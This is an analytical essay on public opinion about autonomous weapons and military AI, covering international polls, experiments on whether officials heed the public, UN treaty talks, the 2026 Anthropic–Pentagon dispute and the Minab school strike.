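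Wording probably explains most of the remaining contrast. Ipsos asked about using lethal autonomous weapons "in war", while the 2026 question describes a defence system that destroys enemy units. Ratings in other countries were also higher than the 2018 poll would suggest. In Germany, 72% opposed the weapons in 2018, yet the average rating in 2026 was slightly above neutral. The best evidence is that Chinese respondents in 2026 tended to agree that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable (4.98), but gave the same average score to the appropriateness of the autonomous defence system. The same people can therefore appear to be opponents or supporters, depending on the question.

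Opinion may also have changed over time, but the Ipsos polls show no steady trend. According to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 47% of Chinese respondents supported using these weapons in 2017. By the end of 2018, support had fallen to 32% and opposition had risen by 24 points, the biggest increase in any country. Opposition then fell by 7 points by 2020, only slightly more than chance could explain.

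A 24-point rise in Chinese opposition in under two years is hard to believe without some dramatic event. Ipsos says it used the same question in all three polls, but Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition to killer robots* (2019) says the 2018 version was slightly revised. If the revision changed the tone of the Chinese translation more than the others, it could have produced much of the rise. But opposition in Russia fell by 10 points between the same two polls, so the revision would have had to push answers in opposite directions in the two countries, or coincide with real changes of opinion.

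Sampling differences are a weaker explanation, at least for the contrast between 2018 and 2026, because Ipsos did the fieldwork both times using its own online panels. The 2018 sample excluded people over 64 and the later one included them, but the same was true in the other countries.

Political caution is harder to rule out, and it may have affected some answers. Respondents in China may worry about who will see their answers, and say what they think the government wants to hear. But caution could explain both results only if respondents believed that the government disapproved of autonomous weapons in 2018 and approved of them in 2026. They could also have avoided the topic by choosing "cannot assess", but fewer people did so in China than in any other country. Taiwan, where criticising the government is safe, had an even higher average for the autonomous lethal system.

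Researchers could use a list experiment to measure how much pressure to give an acceptable answer affects responses. Half the respondents would get a list of four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half would do the same with a list that adds a statement in favour of autonomous weapons. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the added statement, without anyone having to reveal their opinion of it.

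### Estonians want constant control, and Indians have more hope

Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots study shows* (2022) describes a smaller study led by the Estonian military academy. The psychologist Wolfgang Wagner concluded from it that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only "if they were controlled by a human at all times". Estonia borders Russia and is known for its enthusiasm for digital technology, so its public might be expected to be unusually permissive.

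That strict demand rules out a human on the loop, unless monitoring counts as control. *Lay representations of artificial intelligence and autonomous military machines* (Wagner, Viidalepp and colleagues, 2023) analysed focus-group discussions in Estonia about armed and unarmed autonomous military vehicles. Focus groups are useful for studying how people reason about a machine they have never seen, but these had too few participants to estimate what share of Estonians would accept it.

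*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) looked for national differences in the stories people know about AI in war. YouGov surveyed about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The survey covered four kinds of story, in which AI gives its makers smarter weapons, rises up against them, raises the question of what it means to be human, or becomes a companion and guardian. Respondents said which stories they knew and which had influenced them, and could add others in their own words.

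The story about smarter weapons was the best known and most influential in all four countries. Beyond that, the answers differed:

- Many French respondents feared losing control of AI or depending on it too much. Some quoted a warning attributed to the Renaissance writer Rabelais, that science without conscience is the ruin of the soul.
- Indians were more hopeful. One called AI "very helpful to our Indian Army for protecting our people from the war". More than a quarter named films or other works of popular culture, often Indian science fiction such as *Robot*.
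- Japanese respondents were the least certain, and 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them. Some simply rejected war, and others thought Japan lagged behind in military AI.
- Americans worried about malicious users and unreliable machines.

These answers fit the Ipsos results for India, the only country with majority support in 2020 (56%), and for Japan, where 29% were undecided in the same poll. But the answers don't show that films or stories caused the difference. Indians may be hopeful because they associate AI with economic progress, and may then remember films that match that hope. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as Bode and colleagues acknowledge. They did not design their study to represent whole nations or to establish causes.

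In a June 2022 experiment, many Japanese respondents accepted autonomous weapons that would save lives. The Japanese uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about this result, because people without a settled view may depend more on the details a researcher gives them. A different scenario could have produced a very different result.

### Publics that are missing from the surveys

Ukrainians have more experience of drone warfare than almost anyone, but none of these surveys included them. Living under attack could make people more willing to accept a machine that stops missiles or replaces a soldier at the front. It could also make them more aware of what happens when a drone picks the wrong target. Attitudes in Poland or Finland can't show how Ukrainians feel, because people there are not living under attack.

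The available Russian figures on autonomous weapons all predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Opposition was 69% in 2017, 59% in 2018 and 58% in 2020. In 2018, 70% of Russian opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, slightly more than the average of 66% across all countries surveyed. Each Russian sample had only about 500 people, who were more urban and educated than the general population. Russians also took part in Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 aircraft task, which did not measure support for autonomous weapons.

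Russia has since dropped out of the Ipsos series. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reports a poll of 20,025 adults, conducted for Lex International between September 20 and October 4, 2024. The poll covered India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, none of which are in the 2026 survey. It did not cover Russia or Ukraine, and South Africa was the only African country. These polls provide several years of data on public opinion in India but none on Pakistan, though the two are among the world's most heavily armed neighbours.

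## Do decision-makers respond to public opinion on weapons?

Public opinion can slow or speed up delegation only if it affects the people who make the decisions. Political scientists distinguish two ways this can happen in a democracy. Leaders may respond to what voters think, or voters may elect leaders who already agree with them. In the second case, leaders can act in line with public opinion without consulting polls.

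To test whether officials respond to public opinion, researchers tell some that the public supports an action and others that the public opposes it, then ask all of them what they would do. No published experiment appears to have done this for delegating military command to AI. The closest experiments concern a cross-border raid, military advice and nuclear strikes.

### Israeli legislators considered a raid

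In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) presented current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with a hypothetical crisis. Ten armed terrorists planning to take hostages have emerged from a tunnel near the Lebanese border, and some have escaped back into Lebanon. The government is considering sending special forces and planes to attack their bases there, but Israel's security establishment is divided.

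One randomly chosen group of legislators read that the public strongly supported an attack. Polls showed more than 75% of voters in favour, and citizens were demonstrating for it and writing to their representatives. The other group read that the public strongly opposed an attack, with matching details. Legislators who read that the public was in favour were more willing to use force.

According to the article's supplementary information, the survey began on July 10, 2015, and 87 of the 288 people the researchers could contact answered it. With about 43 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between the groups could be as large as 21 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

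The experiment compares strong support with strong opposition and has no control group that read nothing about public opinion, so it cannot show whether support emboldened the legislators, opposition restrained them, or both. This matters for AI weapons because a public that can only restrain its leaders influences them differently from one that can also embolden them.

The legislators also read about an unusually vocal public. Most opponents of autonomous weapons are quieter, so their opposition may influence legislators less than the opinions in the story.

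### Why an official might listen

Fear of losing votes is the most obvious reason decision-makers respond to public opinion. The Israeli legislators rated how likely a government would be to suffer consequences such as losing seats, struggling to pass other policies or falling from power if it went to war against strong public opposition, or stayed out of a war the public strongly supported. They expected serious political damage.

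However, 76% of those who answered were no longer in the Knesset, so fear of losing their own seats can hardly explain their answers. They may still have worried about their party or answered as they would have in office.

Officials might also treat public opinion as evidence about what is right. A minister who would not ask voters whether a radar works might still see their objections as evidence about whether a machine should decide to kill. Campaigners who invoke the Martens Clause reason in a similar way. The experiments do not separate this motive from political caution. Researchers could separate the two by telling some officials that their decision would remain secret, which would remove most of the political risk but leave the moral reason for heeding the public.

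Military officers are not elected, but they may still have reasons to consider public opinion. Lin-Greenberg (2021) points out that unelected officials are expected to base their advice on expertise, yet may have institutional incentives and civic-minded reasons to recommend what the public prefers. For example, an officer may expect an unpopular operation to lose political support halfway through. Lin-Greenberg found that public resistance makes officers wary of recommending force, according to the summary in *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin 2026).

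Public opinion can also influence policy this way, because a minister who ignores polls may still receive advice that reflects them. The same could happen with AI weapons if officers expect an outcry after an accident. But Lin-Greenberg's result is about advice on military operations, and it does not show how officers would weigh a possible outcry against a weapon that might keep their own troops safe.

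### Voters can choose hawks without thinking about AI

Tomz and colleagues tested the other route, elections, by asking citizens to judge imaginary parties or candidates. They surveyed Israelis in March 2016 and Americans in April and September 2017. Each Israeli respondent compared four pairs of parties. The researchers randomly varied each party's economic, security and religious policies, and details such as its leader's gender and political experience.

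In both countries, security policy mattered to voters about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience. They therefore seem willing to choose leaders partly for their views on security.

The Israeli parties' security policies were general, ranging from "definitely dovish" to "definitely hawkish". Few voters are likely to choose a party for its position on autonomous weapons. But in the 2026 nine-country survey, hawkish respondents were more favourable to military AI. If the same is true of politicians, voters who elect a hawk for other reasons may get a leader more willing to delegate to machines.

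### Officials responded more on first use than on retaliation

In *Atomic Responsiveness*, published in November 2025, Herzog and three colleagues asked British parliamentarians, and British and American government employees in policy roles, to consider three nuclear crises. They varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), a summary from the institute where some of the researchers work, gives these results:

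| Scenario | Effect of strong public support |
|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons first, after an Iranian chemical attack | Participants were significantly more willing to endorse a strike, and more likely to believe their country would carry one out |
| Retaliating after a North Korean nuclear strike | Public opinion influenced British officials, but had no significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians |
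| Watching a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan | All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public supported them |

Lauren Sukin, one of the researchers, suggests that strategy and doctrine may dominate once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. In an interview with her university department, Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, she refers to the public's "inability" to constrain retaliation. This claim is stronger than the results support, because British officials did respond to public opinion, and the lack of a significant effect in the other groups does not prove there was none.

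If the same pattern holds for AI weapons, the public would have the most influence over whether a country uses a new kind of weapon before its rivals do. Once a rival had used it, fewer people might object, as the American polls about foreign weapons programmes suggest, and officials might pay less attention to those who still did. Both points are extrapolations, since the polls were about developing weapons and the experiment was about nuclear strikes.

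The result for India suggests that a country's public can also influence foreign officials. For example, officials who believe that the Chinese public supports autonomous weapons may take Chinese threats to use them more seriously and want to prepare. Public opinion could then contribute to an arms race even if the Chinese government ignored it, as long as foreign officials thought it mattered.

### Do officials know what the public thinks?

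In these experiments, the researchers told officials what the public thought, but officials usually have to find out or guess, and their guesses can be wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites included people from Congress, government agencies, universities, think tanks and the media. They consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

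Kertzer and colleagues explain this with a model of how people guess what others think:

estimate = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype

D is how similar the guesser thinks the other group is, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (the same). The model also includes random error, which is left out here. Suppose an official's support for a treaty on AI weapons is 80 out of 100, and their stereotype of ordinary Americans puts the public's support at 30. An official who sees the public as quite different (D = 0.2) would guess 40, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. If D were 0.8, the guess would be 70.

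On domestic issues, politicians tend to overestimate how much the public agrees with them. In foreign policy, Kertzer and colleagues found that elites underestimated public agreement because their stereotype of an inward-looking public outweighed this tendency.

Most Americans in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey favoured working toward a treaty on human control of AI weapons. An official who mistakenly assumes that Americans distrust international commitments might expect much less support and see little to gain from negotiating. Nobody seems to have measured what officials believe the public thinks about autonomous weapons.

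Even officials who read the polls can draw different conclusions from them. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 39% supported developing autonomous weapons, and 53% supported it if other countries did so first. Officials who want these weapons can quote the higher figure, and opponents can quote the lower one.

Leaders can also try to change what the public thinks or avoid asking for its consent. The political scientist Sarah Maxey argues that the challenge for American democracy is how elites "strategically misuse or bypass public consent", rather than public opinion itself. If a government persuades voters that a weapon is necessary and then cites their support, its policy will match public opinion even though public opinion did not cause the policy.

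### Thinking like the public is not responding to it

Officials and voters may also agree without either influencing the other. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 paired tests of the same experiment on elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups almost always moved in the same direction. Experiments on the public can therefore roughly indicate how officials will react to the same information.

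Kertzer's comparison suggests that error rates would sway many generals if they took part in the 2022 drone experiment, as they swayed the public. But those generals would be responding to the error rates, and might make the same choice even if every voter opposed it.

The Israeli and nuclear experiments changed only what officials heard about public opinion, which isolated its influence. Kertzer's comparison was about a different question, so it is not further evidence that public opinion influences policy.

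Elites and the public can also shift their views in the same direction from very different starting points. If news of a threat raises support for a strike from 50% to 60% among citizens and from 20% to 30% among officials, the effect is the same but the two groups still disagree. They seem to disagree substantially about nuclear weapons, according to *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf.

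Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that elites and the public differ on nuclear weapons because most people seldom think about these weapons and know little about them. The same is probably true of military AI, so a poll of voters may be a poor guide to how much authority officials would give a machine. One tentative sign of such a gap is that British citizens expected significantly more accidents from an automated Russian launch system, while British MPs did not.

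### How far do these results apply to AI weapons?

The political damage from using a weapon probably depends on how strongly people object to that type of weapon. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults to compare imaginary military strikes that differed in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Cyberattacks were the most popular, followed in order by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

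In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the same researchers explain that greater effectiveness raised support considerably for weapons people saw as legitimate, but only slightly for weapons they strongly opposed on moral grounds. Offered a nuclear strike that would very probably succeed, 76% of people still preferred a conventional one, although its risk of failure was seven times as high.

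The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but the 2022 drone experiment suggests that Americans object to them less rigidly than to nuclear weapons, since a modest advantage in avoiding civilian deaths won over most people. The comparison is imperfect because avoiding civilian deaths and completing a mission are different benefits. Still, officials might expect opposition to autonomous weapons to fade if the weapons perform well, and might have less reason to fear it than opposition to a nuclear strike.

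The decisions also differ, because a raid or a nuclear strike is a single, dramatic choice, while a military can delegate to machines gradually. It might sign a contract for targeting software, install an update that lets a drone continue after losing its radio link, or adopt a rule that gives operators less time to check each target. The officials who make these choices may never hear from the public about them. They would probably be more sensitive to public opinion after an accident, when voters were paying attention.

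Researchers could use real poll results to test directly whether public opinion influences officials. They could tell one group of officials that most Americans want a human operator to approve lethal force, tell a second group that most support developing autonomous weapons if other countries do so first, and show a third group no poll. All three groups would then decide how much human control a particular weapon needs. Differences between the first two groups' answers would show which finding has more influence, not simply whether support or opposition does.

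Even this experiment would measure only what officials say they would do. An official who changes their answer in a survey after seeing a poll may still lose an argument with colleagues, yield to a contractor or follow an order. Researchers would have to study actual disputes over military AI to find out whether a change in officials' opinions changes policy.

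## Has public pressure slowed or hastened military delegation?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. Activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots five months later, and Carpenter's survey, the first national poll on these weapons, followed a month after that. Officials may have expected objections, but they could not have been following the polls. Later decisions are a better test of the effect of public pressure, because by then governments could find out what people thought.

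### The argument from public conscience

The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, invokes custom and the principles of humanity as well as the public conscience. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that the clause applies to them, and that public opposition makes them unlawful or at least obliges governments to ban them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The International Court of Justice mentioned the clause in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but found no comprehensive ban on them in international law.

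Campaigners for a new treaty don't need the clause, because governments may agree on a treaty for any reason. Polls then serve as political pressure, which is how Human Rights Watch used the 2018 Ipsos poll that the campaign had commissioned. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that "public sentiment is hardening" and called for a treaty. However, the puzzling jump in Chinese opposition accounts for about one point of the five-point rise in average opposition since 2017, and the average did not rise again in 2020.

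Horowitz objected that opinion about autonomous weapons depends too much on context to show what conscience dictates. Later findings that opinion shifts with error rates and rivals' actions have strengthened his case. A ban justified by public opposition could therefore lose that justification when the software improves or a rival builds the weapons.

Campaigners can reply that moral convictions often have conditions. Most people accept killing in self-defence and still have a settled view of murder. A treaty could likewise require human control over attacks on people, for example, but let an autonomous system shoot down missiles. This reply supports the case for a treaty, but not the claim that the clause already forbids every autonomous weapon. For that claim to hold, the public would have to condemn them all, and in 2020 a majority of Indians supported using them.

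Robert Sparrow argues that ignoring widespread revulsion at killing by machine is itself disrespectful, even if the revulsion is only a convention. His argument does not depend on the dispute about law. His critics reply that attitudes deserve weight only if they rest on sound moral reasons.

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* uses two invented cases to judge whether public revulsion is a reason not to use autonomous weapons. In the first, a country at war asks its enemy not to send soldiers of colour against it. The enemy can ignore this racist request. In the second, a country believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks its enemy to use bullets without it. If other bullets worked equally well, the enemy would have some reason to agree, even if the belief were mere superstition. The paper concludes that public revulsion counts, but only weakly, and that more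 direct concerns about respect for human beings can override it. If autonomous weapons spared civilians, saving those lives could be such a concern.

The article also questions how widespread the revulsion is. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, a large minority of all respondents, about 40%, opposed the weapons and said they would cross a moral line. Some opponents who gave other reasons, such as a lack of accountability, may also have had moral objections.

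### Governments at the UN did not follow their publics

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In November 2018, most governments at the annual meeting wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia blocked this and got the time for further talks reduced.

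Ipsos polled 26 countries shortly after that meeting. The table compares public opposition in five of them with what their governments had just done.

| Country | Public opposition to autonomous weapons | Government position, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% | Would not support treaty negotiations |
| Russia | 59% | Would not support treaty negotiations |
| United States | 52% | Would not support treaty negotiations |
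| Brazil | 46% | Formally proposed treaty negotiations |
| Israel | 41% | Would not support treaty negotiations |

If these governments had followed majority opinion, South Korea would have been the keenest on a treaty and Brazil one of the least keen. Five countries are too few to establish a rule, and the Brazilian and Israeli samples were not representative. But the comparison suggests that a government's enemies and weapons programmes affect its position more than public opinion does.

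By 2026 many more governments wanted international rules on AI weapons. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On October 23, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had released a plan for the next major conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years to complete a draft treaty.

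The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It closed on November 21 without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Instead, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and only then will countries decide whether to make it legally binding, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

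The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they are about three-quarters of its 128 members.

The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". Jurist reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, since the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but no government has had to give up a weapon.

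It is hard to say how much of even this progress is due to public opinion. Campaigners, the Red Cross and a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries have kept the subject on the agenda. Polls are only one of the arguments they use, and they might have achieved as much without polls.

They could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Human Rights Watch points out that governments did this for landmines and cluster munitions after talks within the convention had failed. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but it would bind them only if they joined.

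### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also restrain delegation by refusing to sell their software for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this in early 2026. The US military was already using Claude, the company's AI model, for research and intelligence analysis, including within Maven. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to permit its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

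Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws.

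On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Her ruling covered one of the two designations and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

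On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably do so.

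By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, an article on a South Korean news site, that it had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI had reached a deal with the Pentagon in late February, reportedly without the restrictions Anthropic wanted. The military therefore lost a supplier and some time because of Anthropic's refusal, but apparently not the ability to use AI as it wished.

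In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons. Human Rights Watch held up the promise as an example to others, but Google dropped it in 2025.

### Most Americans agreed with Anthropic's position

Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for the think tank ITIF on February 25, 2026, at the height of the dispute.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
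|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% | 77% | 73% |
| The United States should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 16% | 35% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | 53% | 58% | 43% |
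| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |

Democrats and Republicans agreed about human control but disagreed about whether the government should let a company insist on it. Among Republicans who knew of the dispute, 44% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security. A Republican administration could therefore ignore what most Americans wanted without defying its own voters.

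Support for the company's right to set limits is also hard to interpret, because the question covered domestic surveillance as well as autonomous weapons. Some of the 53% who supported that right may have cared only about surveillance. Only 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. This doesn't show that people trusted the companies, since only 14% named AI companies as the institution they trusted most with decisions about AI, the same share as named the military.

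Of all respondents, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot. Many of the opinions about Anthropic were probably new, and a few weeks of news coverage could have changed them.

None of this shows that public opinion caused Anthropic's refusal. The company had taken its position before Morning Consult did the survey, and its stated reasons were reliability and civil rights. The poll gave the company's supporters an argument, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic anyway.

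### Officials who want to move faster cite rivals and soldiers

Public opinion could also have hastened delegation, but the evidence for this is no better. American officials have usually justified military AI by pointing to rivals. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 as a way to counter China by quickly producing large numbers of autonomous systems. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage.

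The other common argument is soldiers' safety. Hegseth and Trump made a version of it against Anthropic, and the appeals court accepted that restricted software could endanger operations.

In these cases, officials do not appear to have claimed that voters were asking for AI weapons, and they would have struggled to find a poll in which most Americans wanted to deploy them. Gallup found that 53% supported developing such weapons if other countries did so first, but that poll came nearly two years after Replicator began, so it cannot have caused the program.

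Still, supporters of autonomous weapons in Carpenter's 2013 survey mostly wanted to protect troops, and mentioning rivals raises support in surveys, so arguments about troop safety and rivals are the most likely to persuade the public. Officials may use them for that reason or because they believe them. Either way, they are asking the public to accept a policy they have already chosen.

Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion on military AI "conditionally permissive". They also use the term "permissive consensus", which political scientists apply to a public that lets its leaders act without pressing them to do so. The American evidence fits this description better than it fits the idea of public demand. Most people accept AI that finds targets, so a government risks little by buying such software, but no case here shows voters pushing a reluctant government to buy it.

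### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, three days after the Morning Consult poll. American forces used Maven to help choose targets, and the military said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, or more than 400 a day. On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 156 people, 120 of them schoolchildren.

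If public pressure can restrain AI-assisted targeting, it should have done so here. Many of the conditions were present: a democracy, heavy use of AI, the deaths of many children and worldwide news coverage.

The role of AI in the strike is disputed. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, which probably resulted from outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, CNN reported that people had ignored warnings in military intelligence systems that the information was out of date. In September, officials told Bloomberg News about a "cascade of preventable failures", including cuts to staff who protect civilians, too little time to compile targets and too much reliance on AI.

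These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. People needed to question computers more if they relied too much on software, and less if they ignored a computer's warning. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

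Maven supports decisions, and people remained responsible for approving strikes. None of these reports describes a machine that attacked by itself. Human approval, the safeguard that 79% of Americans had asked for three days earlier, was formally in place but did not prevent the strike on the school.

Anthropic's restrictions would not have prevented the Minab strike either. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know whether Claude had been used in the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. Those lines concerned autonomous weapons, not AI that helps people choose targets.

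### Did the war change people's minds?

No pollster appears to have asked Americans the same question about AI weapons before and after the war began. The nearest comparison is between the 79% in the earlier Morning Consult poll and the 73% who supported a rule requiring a human operator to approve lethal force in a March 6–8 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The figures are close, so there is no sign of a large shift.

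The comparison is weak, because the two questions differed and both figures were so high that they had little room to rise. The March respondents also answered before the New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary findings. On March 7, Trump was still blaming Iran for the strike. People who thought an Iranian missile had hit the school had no reason to reconsider American targeting software.

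Other surveys can't show whether opinion changed. Jungherr and colleagues began their nine-country survey in January, before the war, so it can't measure the war's effect. CBS News and YouGov asked about military use of AI on March 16–19, after the inquiry's findings had become public, but there are no earlier answers to the same question for comparison. Views of the war and of Trump would also affect the answers.

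The war did not visibly slow the adoption of AI. Public reaction did not stop the Pentagon from making Maven a formal programme in March, the month after the strike. The Pentagon may have planned this long before, so the timing does not show that officials weighed the reaction and dismissed it.

Some members of Congress condemned the use of AI in the war. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but the ban would not have affected the attack on Minab. Congress could still respond with rules on targeting if the Pentagon publishes its findings.

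### Autumn 2026 polls on human control of AI

By autumn 2026, Americans were clearly worried about losing control of AI. The main polls were about AI in general, though, not about weapons:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Independent safety standards for AI companies had 86% support, even if they slowed development.
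- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on October 8, describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Someone who wants AI under human control may be thinking of a superintelligent machine, a chatbot or their job, and may never have considered who approves an air strike. They could also want the government to control AI companies strictly but let the armed forces use AI as they choose. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction by exempting military systems.

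Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. This result is more relevant to weapons than the headline figures because requiring a human operator addresses only the second fear. If the first is stronger, people might care more about which targets a government chooses than about whether a person or a machine approves them.

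The AP-NORC poll also casts some doubt on how far the argument about China reflects public priorities. Fortune reports that just under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with countries such as China in AI. Far more wanted it to ensure human control. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats, so the argument may matter more to the voters the Trump administration depends on.

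These worries could still spread to weapons. The 2026 nine-country survey found that people judge military AI largely by their views of AI in general, especially its benefits. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But that figure had hardly changed since March, so it doesn't show that support for military AI was about to fall.

### Why strong opinions may have little effect

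People can't object to a weapon or a mistake they don't know about. Some of the Replicator contracts are classified, and so are many details of how the military chooses targets. Even members of Congress worried that the Pentagon would classify its findings on Minab. If they never learn what part AI played, they will find it hard to write a rule to prevent a similar strike.

Most people also have other worries about AI. In the Morning Consult poll, 54% were very concerned about AI-controlled weapons that fire without human involvement. But between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each of the six dangers listed, which included misinformation and online tracking. An official could conclude from these results that the public was anxious about AI, but not that weapons in particular would decide anyone's vote.

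Gradual adoption gives the public few occasions to object. There was no national debate about putting Claude into military software, but by 2026 it had become part of so many systems that the Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline for removing it. The defense secretary wanted the software gone and could not remove it on time, so voters would probably find it even harder to reverse the adoption of another AI system they disliked.

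Governments can also meet the most popular demand without changing much, because officials can truthfully say that a person approves every strike even if the approval is nominal. Jungherr and colleagues warn that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful". An opponent of autonomous weapons might hear that a human makes the final decision and stop worrying.

Secrecy and inattention weaken pressure for faster adoption too. Americans who want autonomous weapons because China is building them know as little about the Pentagon's classified contracts as those who want a ban.
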